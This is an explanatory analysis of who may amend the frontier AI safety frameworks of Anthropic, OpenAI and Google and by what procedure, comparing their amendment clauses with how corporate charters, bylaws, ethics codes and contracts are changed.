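# Amending AI Developers' Safety Frameworks: Who May Change Them and by What Procedure

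## What a safety framework is and how one gets changed

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts harm as severe in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies write these policies themselves, publish them on their own websites, and revise them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is the ninth version and has been in force since July 2026.

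The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Some companies have since revised their frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework is now the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

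### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have the same four parts. The developer names the risks it will watch for. For each risk, it describes a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or further action. It lists the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). It also names the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

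OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

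In August 2026, after testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened security and monitoring around Astra and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls. In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

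### Voluntary documents and legal ones

Anthropic calls the RSP its "voluntary framework" and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. That California law has required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. OpenAI likewise has the Preparedness Framework, which is its own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. AI companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

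In both pairs, the voluntary document is the one that may go further than the law requires. Anthropic describes the RSP this way, and OpenAI (2026) says the same of the Preparedness Framework. So a company's more ambitious promises tend to appear in the voluntary document.

### Who takes part

The chief executive takes part in most of the important decisions under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive works with a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee who carries out the RSP, proposes updates to it and makes judgment calls about its meaning. Meta gives similar work to a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to its Chief AI Officer.

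OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, studies test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can also decide without them. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board of directors is above the executives and can normally replace the chief executive. Boards often hand part of their work to a small committee of directors, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee is responsible for overseeing safety decisions. Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and select some of its directors.

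Stockholders own the company, and in an ordinary corporation they elect the board. They also vote on changes to its charter. They have no such part in changing a safety framework, at least under the amendment clauses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (An amendment clause is the passage of a framework on how the framework itself may change.)

### The stages of an amendment

An amendment is a change to the framework's text. If executives reinterpret the text or grant a one-off exception, the text doesn't change, so none of the steps below are required.

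An amendment starts with a proposal, which at Anthropic comes from the chief executive and the RSO. Reviewers, such as an advisory group, company lawyers or an outside trust, then read the draft and comment on it. Next, someone with the authority to approve the change does so; at Anthropic, that is the board. The company then publishes the new text, which starts to govern decisions on its effective date. The time between publication and the effective date is the notice period. It can be zero, since Anthropic allows itself to publish a change on the day it takes effect. Finally, the company records the differences in either a changelog, which describes what changed, or a redline, which is a copy of the text with every altered word marked.

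The changelog matters because the new text alone doesn't show what it replaced. Before July 2026, Anthropic had promised to share its full Risk Reports, which are its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, with all regular-clearance staff. Under version 3.4, it promises the full reports to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest of the staff. The changelog records this change and Anthropic's explanation that some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

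The biggest change is less well documented. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, but the changelog entry is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a separate post. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions on a public page, with redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0. The omission may be innocent, since a redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all the text as changed. Still, anyone who wants to know which promises were removed has to trust the company's summary or compare the two documents.

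The steps need not come in this order. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons.

### Approval, consultation and notification

A company can involve other people in an amendment through approval, consultation or notification. If a change requires someone's approval, it cannot take effect until they give it. If the company must consult someone, it has to ask for their view before deciding but does not have to follow it. If the company must notify someone, it has to tell them of the change, either before or after making it.

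The difference becomes clear when somebody objects. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time between full rounds of model tests from three months to six. Suppose a company proposes the same change today, and an oversight body replies that six months is too long.

- If the change needs the body's approval, the interval stays at three months.
- If the company has to consult the body, the executives must hear the objection before they decide, and may then adopt six months anyway.
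- If the company only has to notify the body, six months may already be in force when the objection arrives.

One body can hold all of these positions at once, so describing the Trust as "overseeing" the RSP conveys very little about its powers. Under the current RSP, Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report, and it must consult the Trust on amendments to the RSP. It notifies the Trust of an ordinary Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the Trust and the board must approve it.

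OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership, but the decision stands unless the board acts. This power to reverse is weaker than a power to approve, because a board that is busy or badly briefed lets a change through by doing nothing.

### Binding and updating

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs an outsider's approval to change its voluntary framework. This is the central problem with such documents, because a promise that its maker can rewrite is only as binding as the procedure for rewriting it. If a chief executive could change the text alone and overnight, the public could learn little from it beyond the chief executive's current plans. Requiring a board vote and a published explanation makes the promise harder and more embarrassing to abandon.

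Both companies have rewritten important promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that commitment dated back to the first version, in which Anthropic promised to pause if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time.

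Version 3.0 separated the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument may well be right, and the company made it publicly. Anthropic also kept a promise to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Even so, the board ended the commitment that people had read in 2025 by approving a different text.

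Fortune (2025) reported a similar change at OpenAI. The company's April 2025 update replaced its earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Safety experts disagreed about the changes.

SB 53 helps a little. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep commitments like these from being "abandoned quietly". It mainly prevents quiet changes, since a developer can still amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

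A strict amendment procedure also constrains a developer less when the framework is vague, because a developer with no definite commitments can change what it does without amending the text. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, triple the current median.

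But a framework for a fast-moving technology will soon be wrong if nobody can change it. Anthropic's first RSP soon became outdated. It required a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic reported that it had missed one deadline by three days because its staff were still improving the tests. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold, which the company's methods could not measure with any confidence. Another provision would have required heavier safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but Anthropic later judged that this level of ability did not need them. These are Anthropic's own reasons for loosening its rules, so they deserve some suspicion, though the admission about the deadline is specific and unflattering. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI dropped a method of checking safeguards that it had come to regard as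 flawed.

Even a threshold that a company intends to keep may need rewording. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Developers seem to have expected such changes from the start. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, while only eight set conditions for halting the development of a model.

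Amendments can also tighten a framework. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research by amendment in 2024, and an April 2026 amendment gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. A procedure that slowed every change would have slowed these too. However, the board could remove the Trust's new power, like anything else in the RSP, by another amendment. Anthropic would have to consult the Trust on that amendment but would not need its approval.

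## What each developer's framework says about changing it

Under a single item near the end of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and the Trust gives its view. The board could therefore take powers away from the Trust. OpenAI's two frameworks each have an amendment clause, and Google has one. All three developers' clauses are short, and only Anthropic's requires anyone outside management to agree before a change takes effect.

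### Anthropic: the board approves every change

Anthropic's clause covers "changes to the RSP" and makes no exception for small ones. As worded, it requires the board to approve the correction of a typo (version 3.4 had some) as well as a rewrite of the whole policy. This is useful to outsiders because nobody at the company can decide that a change is too minor for the directors to see.

The right to propose amendments is much narrower and belongs to the chief executive and the RSO. Read literally, the "and" means that both must support a draft before the board votes on it. The clause gives neither the board nor the Trust a way to start an amendment, so the directors' power on paper is to turn drafts down. In practice, a board that wanted a stricter threshold could tell the chief executive to propose one, and could look for a new chief executive if the present one refused.

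Anthropic describes the Trust's role only as "in consultation with the LTBT". It doesn't specify who does the consulting, how long the trustees have to review a draft, or whether anyone would learn that they had objected. A phone call on the morning of the vote would seem to be enough. Anthropic is more specific about Risk Reports in the same policy. It promises to send a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and it asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

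The approval rule has hardly changed, but it now covers less. The first RSP, from September 2023, already required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and version 2.2, from May 2025, had the same two proposers as today. Originally the board also approved the company's tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic ended that in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

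Version 3.0 then put the company's concrete plans for better safeguards into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals in the Roadmap as "not hard commitments" and reserves the right to change them, without saying who must approve a change. It must show the Roadmap to the board, the Trust and all full-time employees, and must discuss any changes in its next Risk Report. It also promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it is falling short.

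Somewhat oddly, the RSP requires a board vote to change any of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, but does not require one to change Anthropic's own goals in the Roadmap.

There is a sensible case for keeping details away from the board, since directors have no special skill at choosing between, for example, two classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). Anthropic currently uses classifiers, among other safeguards, to protect its models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It allows itself to change the specifics as long as the protection stays at least as strong and it reports the change. But the people running the safeguards also judge whether the protection is still as strong.

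Where the approval rule does apply, others can check whether Anthropic followed it. Anthropic must hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Employees can also report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If management published a new RSP without a board vote, that would be a clear breach, and a reviewer could probably confirm it by asking for the board's minutes.

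### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the chief executive decides

OpenAI described its amendment process in more detail in 2023 than it does now. Under the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, any team in the company could propose a change by writing out the new wording and summarising the evidence for and against it. The proposal went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair forwarded it to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee with suggested next steps and shared it with the board at the same time. The chief executive or designee made the decision, which the board could reverse.

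In the current version, from April 2025, OpenAI shortened the clause and no longer specifies who may propose an amendment or what a proposal must contain. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's standard decision-making process. The chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions" in that process.

The advisory group is a weak check on the chief executive. The chief executive or a designee appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chair alone can therefore settle what the group recommends to the chief executive. The group can approve threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, but it can only advise on the text of the framework.

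The board's remaining power is to reverse a decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework includes two worked examples of its process, one about a dangerously persuasive model and one about a forecast of critical hacking ability. In both, the directors only let the executives' decisions stand. The examples involve safety decisions, not amendments, but amendments follow the same process.

OpenAI's board can reverse only the decisions it knows about, and the 2025 rules guarantee it less information than the 2023 rules did. In the 2023 text, OpenAI promised to give the board documentation "without needing to proactively ask" and to consult it on appointments to the advisory group. Neither promise appears in the 2025 decision rules. The board's Safety and Security Committee now has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports and information. The entry headed "Clarify the governance process" in OpenAI's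 changelog for that version mentions neither omission. The directors may still receive the same papers as before, but OpenAI used its amendment procedure to rewrite that procedure, and the new version guarantees the board a smaller role.

All this matters more because the framework contains an instruction that management might want to change in a hurry. Its strictest instruction, which applies to each Critical threshold, is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has not yet written that standard, and the framework has no separate rule for approving it, so the decision falls to the chief executive or a designee, like any other.

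OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Some Astra training went ahead in environments that met the new security requirements. OpenAI may have regarded those requirements as the missing standard, or it may have reasoned that the instruction to halt did not apply while Astra's level was uncertain. Either way, it set the new requirements without first publishing an amended framework.

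OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its safety framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced this conclusion, still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force.

OpenAI also said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach develops, but the amendment clause gives outsiders no role. The company can therefore choose whom to consult, when, and whether to take their advice.

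### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: no named approver

The framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy California and the EU has a section headed "Update and approval process". The section explains how updates happen but does not mention anyone approving them.

Proposals to change OpenAI's framework can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary to keep the document adequate and "state-of-the-art". If an update is material, OpenAI presents it "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU.

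OpenAI doesn't specify whether the directors see an update before or after it takes effect, so the clause would permit either. Seeing it beforehand would be something like consultation, although nobody has to ask for their opinion, while seeing it afterwards would be notification. OpenAI also doesn't say what happens if the directors dislike the update.

The chief executive, who has the final say under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most likely approves updates. OpenAI refers readers of the newer document to the decision rules in that framework, but only for "deployment governance", meaning decisions about releasing models. One could also argue that the legal department approves updates, since it determines which ones are necessary. The Irish board might claim a say over the European side, because its company is responsible for complying with the EU Code and its directors oversee systemic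 risk "for EU purposes". A different company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance in California. The two companies share one document, and the clause has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

Without a named approver, an outside reviewer can't call a published update invalid on the grounds that the wrong person approved it.

OpenAI's two procedures also overlap. The Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability appears almost word for word as the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. Rewording it in the Preparedness Framework requires a decision by the chief executive or a designee, while rewording it in the Frontier Governance Framework means going through the legal department and, if the change is material, presenting it to both sets of directors. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so presumably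 it would change the definition there first and then update the Frontier Governance Framework to match. The directors who receive that update would see a decision that management had already made.

### Google: review by unnamed bodies

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. In the overview of the latest version, Google writes, "We may change our approach over time". A clause near the end allows Google to update the risks the framework covers, its capability thresholds, and its testing and mitigation methods after assessing whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The new version will then be "reviewed by the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

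Google doesn't say who proposes or approves changes to its framework, and it doesn't identify the bodies that review them. The word "reviewed" also doesn't make clear whether those bodies can reject a change. By contrast, Google requires approval before the general release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds. The release can go ahead "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", though Google doesn't identify that function either.

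Anthropic does the opposite. Its chief executive and RSO can normally approve a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it, but they need the board's approval to change the policy. This seems the better arrangement, because a bad amendment affects every later model rather than just one.

Outside the framework, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google does not connect either body to amendments. If the Council is one of the "appropriate" bodies, some of Alphabet's directors see each new version of the framework, but perhaps none do if the Launch Review forum does the reviewing.

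Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance, but it does not clear this up. In it, Google says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities but does not say what they are. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

Google also has less need to amend its framework than Anthropic or OpenAI, because the text gives it more discretion. It can choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. It can move the "alert thresholds" that give early warning of danger if it judges that the model is still far from the actual danger threshold. It can also depart from its recommended security levels if it "otherwise" assesses that its security is adequate.

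### The rules side by side

| Framework | Who proposes | Who approves | Who gives a view | Who receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and RSO | Board | The Trust | The public, by the effective date |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Any team | Chief executive or designee; board may reverse | Safety Advisory Group | Board |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not stated | Chief executive or designee; board may reverse | Safety Advisory Group | Board committee, through "visibility into processes" |
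| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group, the heads of two safety teams, three other named officers, or executive leadership | Not stated | "Relevant internal stakeholders" | For material updates: two sets of directors, and the public within 30 days |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Not stated |

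### What happens where a framework is silent

Where the table has a gap, the default comes from how companies normally work. A board has authority over the company and leaves most of the daily business to executives. If executives can issue a policy on their own authority, they can also change or withdraw it, unless a law, the company's charter or an instruction from the board stops them. Management can therefore rewrite a framework with no approval rule as it would a travel policy, without having to hear from anyone else first.

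A sentence like Google's "We may change our approach over time" adds little, because Google could change its approach anyway. The sentence mainly makes it harder for readers to complain that a change surprised them.

Compared with the default, the clause letting OpenAI's board reverse an amendment to the Preparedness Framework adds little, because a board can ordinarily overrule its executives whether or not a policy mentions it. The clause records this power and may make directors a little more willing to use it. Anthropic's clause changes more, because without it the chief executive could amend the RSP alone.

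Many frameworks probably don't say who approves changes, which leaves the decision to the company's default process. All twelve in METR's comparison, which included those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, provide for their own revision, but a company can promise to revise a document without saying who decides on the revision. The new legal requirements may not do much to change this. METR (2025) published an outline of a framework designed around the EU Code and SB 53. Its section on updates has headings for what triggers an assessment, what the assessment contains and the changelog, but none for approval. OpenAI's newer framework and Google's similarly give plenty of detail about assessing the framework and very little about who decides to change it.

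The usual argument for letting management change a framework is speed. Executives know the technology, and a company that has just discovered a dangerous capability shouldn't have to wait for a quarterly board meeting to tighten its rules. OpenAI's response in August is a fair example, since the company introduced strict new controls within weeks.

However, Anthropic's record suggests that a board vote need not take long. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company put five new versions of the RSP into effect, each of which needed the board's approval. In the same period, Google published one new version of its framework, and OpenAI didn't change its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic therefore amended its framework most often, even though it has the most demanding approval rule. The number of versions doesn't show whether Anthropic's directors review amendments quickly and attentively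 or approve whatever they receive, because the company publishes the amendments that passed but not any drafts that failed.

### Who outside management can stop an amendment

Anthropic gives people outside management the most power over changes to its framework. Its directors must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from both management and the board. The Trust cannot block a change, but none of these clauses gives an independent body a larger role.

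Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the directors can reverse an amendment if they learn of it and choose to act. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only to show them material updates. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has legal force behind it, therefore gives directors a weaker written role than the voluntary Preparedness Framework, although they presumably keep their ordinary authority over the executives in both cases.

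Google ranks last because its clause doesn't guarantee that anyone outside management sees an amendment. It could easily improve its position by naming its reviewing bodies. If one of them is the AGI Futures Council, and the Council can refuse a new version, Google already has an undisclosed check that is stronger than either of OpenAI's.

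## How charters, bylaws, ethics codes and contracts are amended

Companies already have documents that are harder to change than a safety framework. The hardest is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which creates the company and sets out its stockholders' rights. The board and the stockholders must both agree to change it. Either can usually change the bylaws, the rules for running the company, without the other. Policies that the board adopts by an ordinary vote rank below the bylaws, and policies that executives issue and can withdraw on their own authority rank below those.

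On this scale, Anthropic's RSP is a board policy, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a management policy that the board can overrule. Google's framework could be either, since Google doesn't identify who approves changes to it. Delaware law applies to all three companies (in Google's case through its parent, Alphabet), so they could have chosen the stronger protections it allows.

### Charters

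Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors must first pass a resolution that sets out the charter amendment and declares it advisable, then put it to the stockholders. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must vote in favour, which is harder to achieve than a majority of the votes cast. If a company has 100 million voting shares, and stockholders vote 45 million shares for the amendment and 15 million against, it fails despite winning three-quarters of the votes cast, because 45 million is less than half of all the shares.

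According to the H2O Open Casebook, an online law textbook, only a company's directors can start a charter amendment, and its stockholders must approve it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar division, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

Delaware law lets a company make a few charter changes, including a new name, without a stockholder vote. Anthropic's amendment clause has no such exceptions. Delaware's approach seems better than letting management decide which changes are trivial, because the law lists the exempt changes in advance.

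Many companies have several classes of stock with different rights. If an amendment would harm the special rights of one class, the holders of that class vote separately and can block it. They probably couldn't use this vote to block the removal of a safety promise. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2024) held that an amendment shielding Fox Corporation's officers from some claims for damages did not require a separate vote by Class A stockholders, because the ability to bring such claims was not a special right of that class. A promise that protects the general public looks even less like a special right of one class.

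A charter can require more than a majority vote of the stock, of one class of stock or of the directors. If it requires a two-thirds vote of the stock to delete a safety promise, a bare majority cannot get around this by first removing the two-thirds rule, because the Delaware Code requires a two-thirds vote to remove that rule too. Making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision of the body that made it is called entrenchment.

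A board can't entrench its own policy so easily. If Anthropic's directors added a sentence to the RSP requiring a unanimous board vote to amend it, a majority of them could presumably delete that sentence. Under the Delaware Code, a majority vote at a valid meeting counts as the board's decision unless the charter or bylaws require more.

A company could put a safety promise in its charter, which may contain any lawful provision for managing the business or limiting the directors' powers. But a technical threshold may be wrong within a year, as Anthropic found with its first RSP. The Delaware Code partly addresses this problem by letting a charter provision depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named person or body, as long as the charter explains clearly how those facts affect it. The charter could contain the promise and leave an independent testing organisation to decide whether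 a model has crossed the threshold. The law would also let the company make that decision itself, but then management could weaken the promise without amending the charter.

A stockholder vote is also a weak check if managers hold most of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned Nasdaq listing, describes a special share that will give the company's co-founders, including the chief executive, 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

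### Bylaws and board policies

Stockholders always have the power to amend the bylaws. A charter may give directors the same power, and H2O Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 109* notes that most charters do. Either group could therefore usually delete a safety promise from the bylaws without the other's consent. If the directors deleted it, the stockholders could vote to restore it, whereas they could restore a charter provision only if the board proposed it.

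Such a bylaw might not be valid. Under the Delaware Code, the board directs the company's business except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and this exception doesn't mention bylaws. Directors who wanted to release a model could therefore argue that a bylaw couldn't stop them, though this argument would be weaker against a charter provision.

Board policies are easier to change than bylaws. A valid meeting normally requires a majority of the directors, and a majority of those present can decide. On a board of seven, three directors could therefore change a policy at a meeting of four. The board can also delegate policy changes to a committee, whereas only the full board can use the directors' power to amend bylaws.

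Some boards state that their policies do not bind them. One company listed on the New York Stock Exchange describes its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) as "a flexible framework" and "not as a set of legally binding obligations". Its directors can depart from the guidelines and point to that sentence if a stockholder complains.

### Ethics codes for senior officers

The closest parallel to a safety framework is probably a public company's code of ethics. The company writes the code itself and can change it, but US securities law requires it to disclose the changes. The present rules stem from Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accountability. *Code of ethics* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations) does not require a company to adopt a code for its chief executive and senior finance officers, but a company without one must explain why.

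A company with an ethics code must disclose the date and nature of any substantive amendment within four business days. It does this either on its own website, if it has told investors to look there, or on *Form 8-K*, which companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Technical and administrative edits are exempt.

The same rule covers waivers, which let someone depart materially from the code. The company must name the person who received the waiver. It must also report an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A similar provision would be useful in safety frameworks, because the developers' amendment clauses don't cover exceptions.

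OpenAI continued some training of Astra although its Preparedness Framework may have required a halt. If a public company's ethics code had placed a similar requirement on its chief executive, and the training had been a material departure from it, the company would have had to disclose the departure within days of approving it. It would also have had to disclose the departure if it had taken no action.

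Stock exchanges also require approval for ethics waivers. Nasdaq allows only the board or a board committee to grant waivers to directors and executive officers, and the company must publish its reasons. Until 2023 the full board had to decide, but Nasdaq relaxed the rule to match the New York Stock Exchange's, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023). Waivers have been relatively rare, according to Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites*. Companies may seldom need them or may not want to announce them.

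A listed AI developer has no comparable duty to report changes in its safety framework to the SEC. The 2023 text of Form 8-K has items for amendments to the charter, the bylaws and the ethics code, but none for safety policies. A company that considers a framework change important to investors may report it under "Other Events", which is optional. If Anthropic lists on Nasdaq, it will have a four-day deadline for disclosing an amendment to its officers' ethics code, but no such deadline for the RSP. Anthropic's own rule is faster, since it requires publication by the effective date, but its board could change that rule.

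California's SB 53 comes closer, since it requires published reasons for changes, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate frameworks to satisfy it.

Copying a safety promise into a developer's ethics code might not give it the full protection of the ethics rules. The SEC's rule covers amendments about particular subjects, such as conflicts of interest, accurate disclosure and compliance with the law, and may not cover a promise about deploying models. Nasdaq's waiver rule covers the whole code, but it doesn't specify who must approve an amendment. An executive might therefore need the board's permission and a public announcement to ignore the promise once, while the company might need neither to delete it.

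### Contracts and illusory promises

A contract can protect a promise better than a charter, bylaws or an ethics code, because a company normally needs the other party's agreement to change it. But companies often reserve the right to rewrite their contracts with customers, and courts have sometimes refused to enforce promises that the company was free to change.

The best-known example is a lawsuit against Blockbuster, which rented films online. Customers alleged that it sent their rental choices to Facebook, which showed them to the customers' friends. They sued under a privacy law that set damages at $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster asked the court to send the case to arbitration, because its terms and conditions required customers to settle disputes in private arbitration and barred class actions. The same terms allowed Blockbuster to change any part of them "at any time, and at its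 sole discretion", with or without notice.

In April 2009, in *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused Blockbuster's request to send the dispute to arbitration. Under Texas law, a contract is binding only if each side gives something in exchange. Blockbuster had apparently promised to arbitrate too, but it could rewrite the clause after a dispute arose and apply the new version to that dispute. The court called the clause "illusory", meaning that Blockbuster had not really committed itself to anything. Blockbuster hadn't tried to make a retroactive change, but the court held that the power to make one was enough to make the clause illusory.

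The judge ruled only on Blockbuster's arbitration clause, although Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the company could no longer rely on any of its terms. Even this narrow ruling mattered to other companies, because the right to change terms at will was "industry-standard and entirely typical", as Eric Goldman wrote in *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!* (2009). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Arbitration Clause Rendered Illusory and Unenforceable by Unilateral Amendment Clause* (2024) describes a later case against a retailer in which a federal court in Virginia reached a similar result.

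The Texas Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *In re Halliburton Co.* (2002), where it enforced an employer's arbitration agreement. Halliburton could also amend its agreement, but no amendment applied to a dispute that the company already knew about. It could end the agreement only after giving employees reasonable notice and waiting ten days, and disputes that had already arisen stayed under the old rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found no such limits in Blockbuster's terms. A company can therefore keep the right to change a promise and still be bound by it, if it gives up the power to change the rules for a dispute that has already begun. The equivalent for a safety framework would be a rule that amendments don't apply to a model already in testing.

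Most safety frameworks probably aren't contracts, because members of the public give the developer nothing in exchange for its promises, so these cases don't determine whether the frameworks are enforceable. The cases matter if a developer puts a safety promise into an agreement with a customer. Unlike Blockbuster's customers, who wanted to escape a clause, that customer would want to enforce one. If the developer had kept the right to rewrite the promise at will, its lawyers could argue that the promise never bound it. Courts in different states may also disagree about how much freedom to make changes is too much.

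### One promise in seven places

Suppose a developer has promised that "we will not deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y", and its chief executive now wants to delete that sentence. The table shows what the deletion would require, and who could sue if the company broke the promise while it was still in force.

| Where the promise is | Who must agree to delete it | Fastest deletion | Who could sue over a breach |
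|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock, or more if the charter requires it | Same day by written consent; otherwise at least 10 days' notice of a stockholder meeting | Stockholders |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, or usually the full board alone | Same day | Stockholders, if the bylaw is valid |
| Board policy | A majority of directors at a valid meeting | Same day | Probably nobody directly; stockholders might accuse directors of failing in their duties |
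| Ethics code | Whoever the company's own rules name | Same day, with disclosure within four business days if the SEC's rule applies | Probably nobody directly; the SEC could act over missing disclosure |
| Management policy | The chief executive or another authorised executive | Same day | Probably nobody directly; regulators might act if the promise misled people |
| Contract with fixed terms | The other party | As soon as the other party agrees | The other party |
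| Contract the company can rewrite | The company alone | On posting the new terms | Perhaps nobody, if the promise is illusory |

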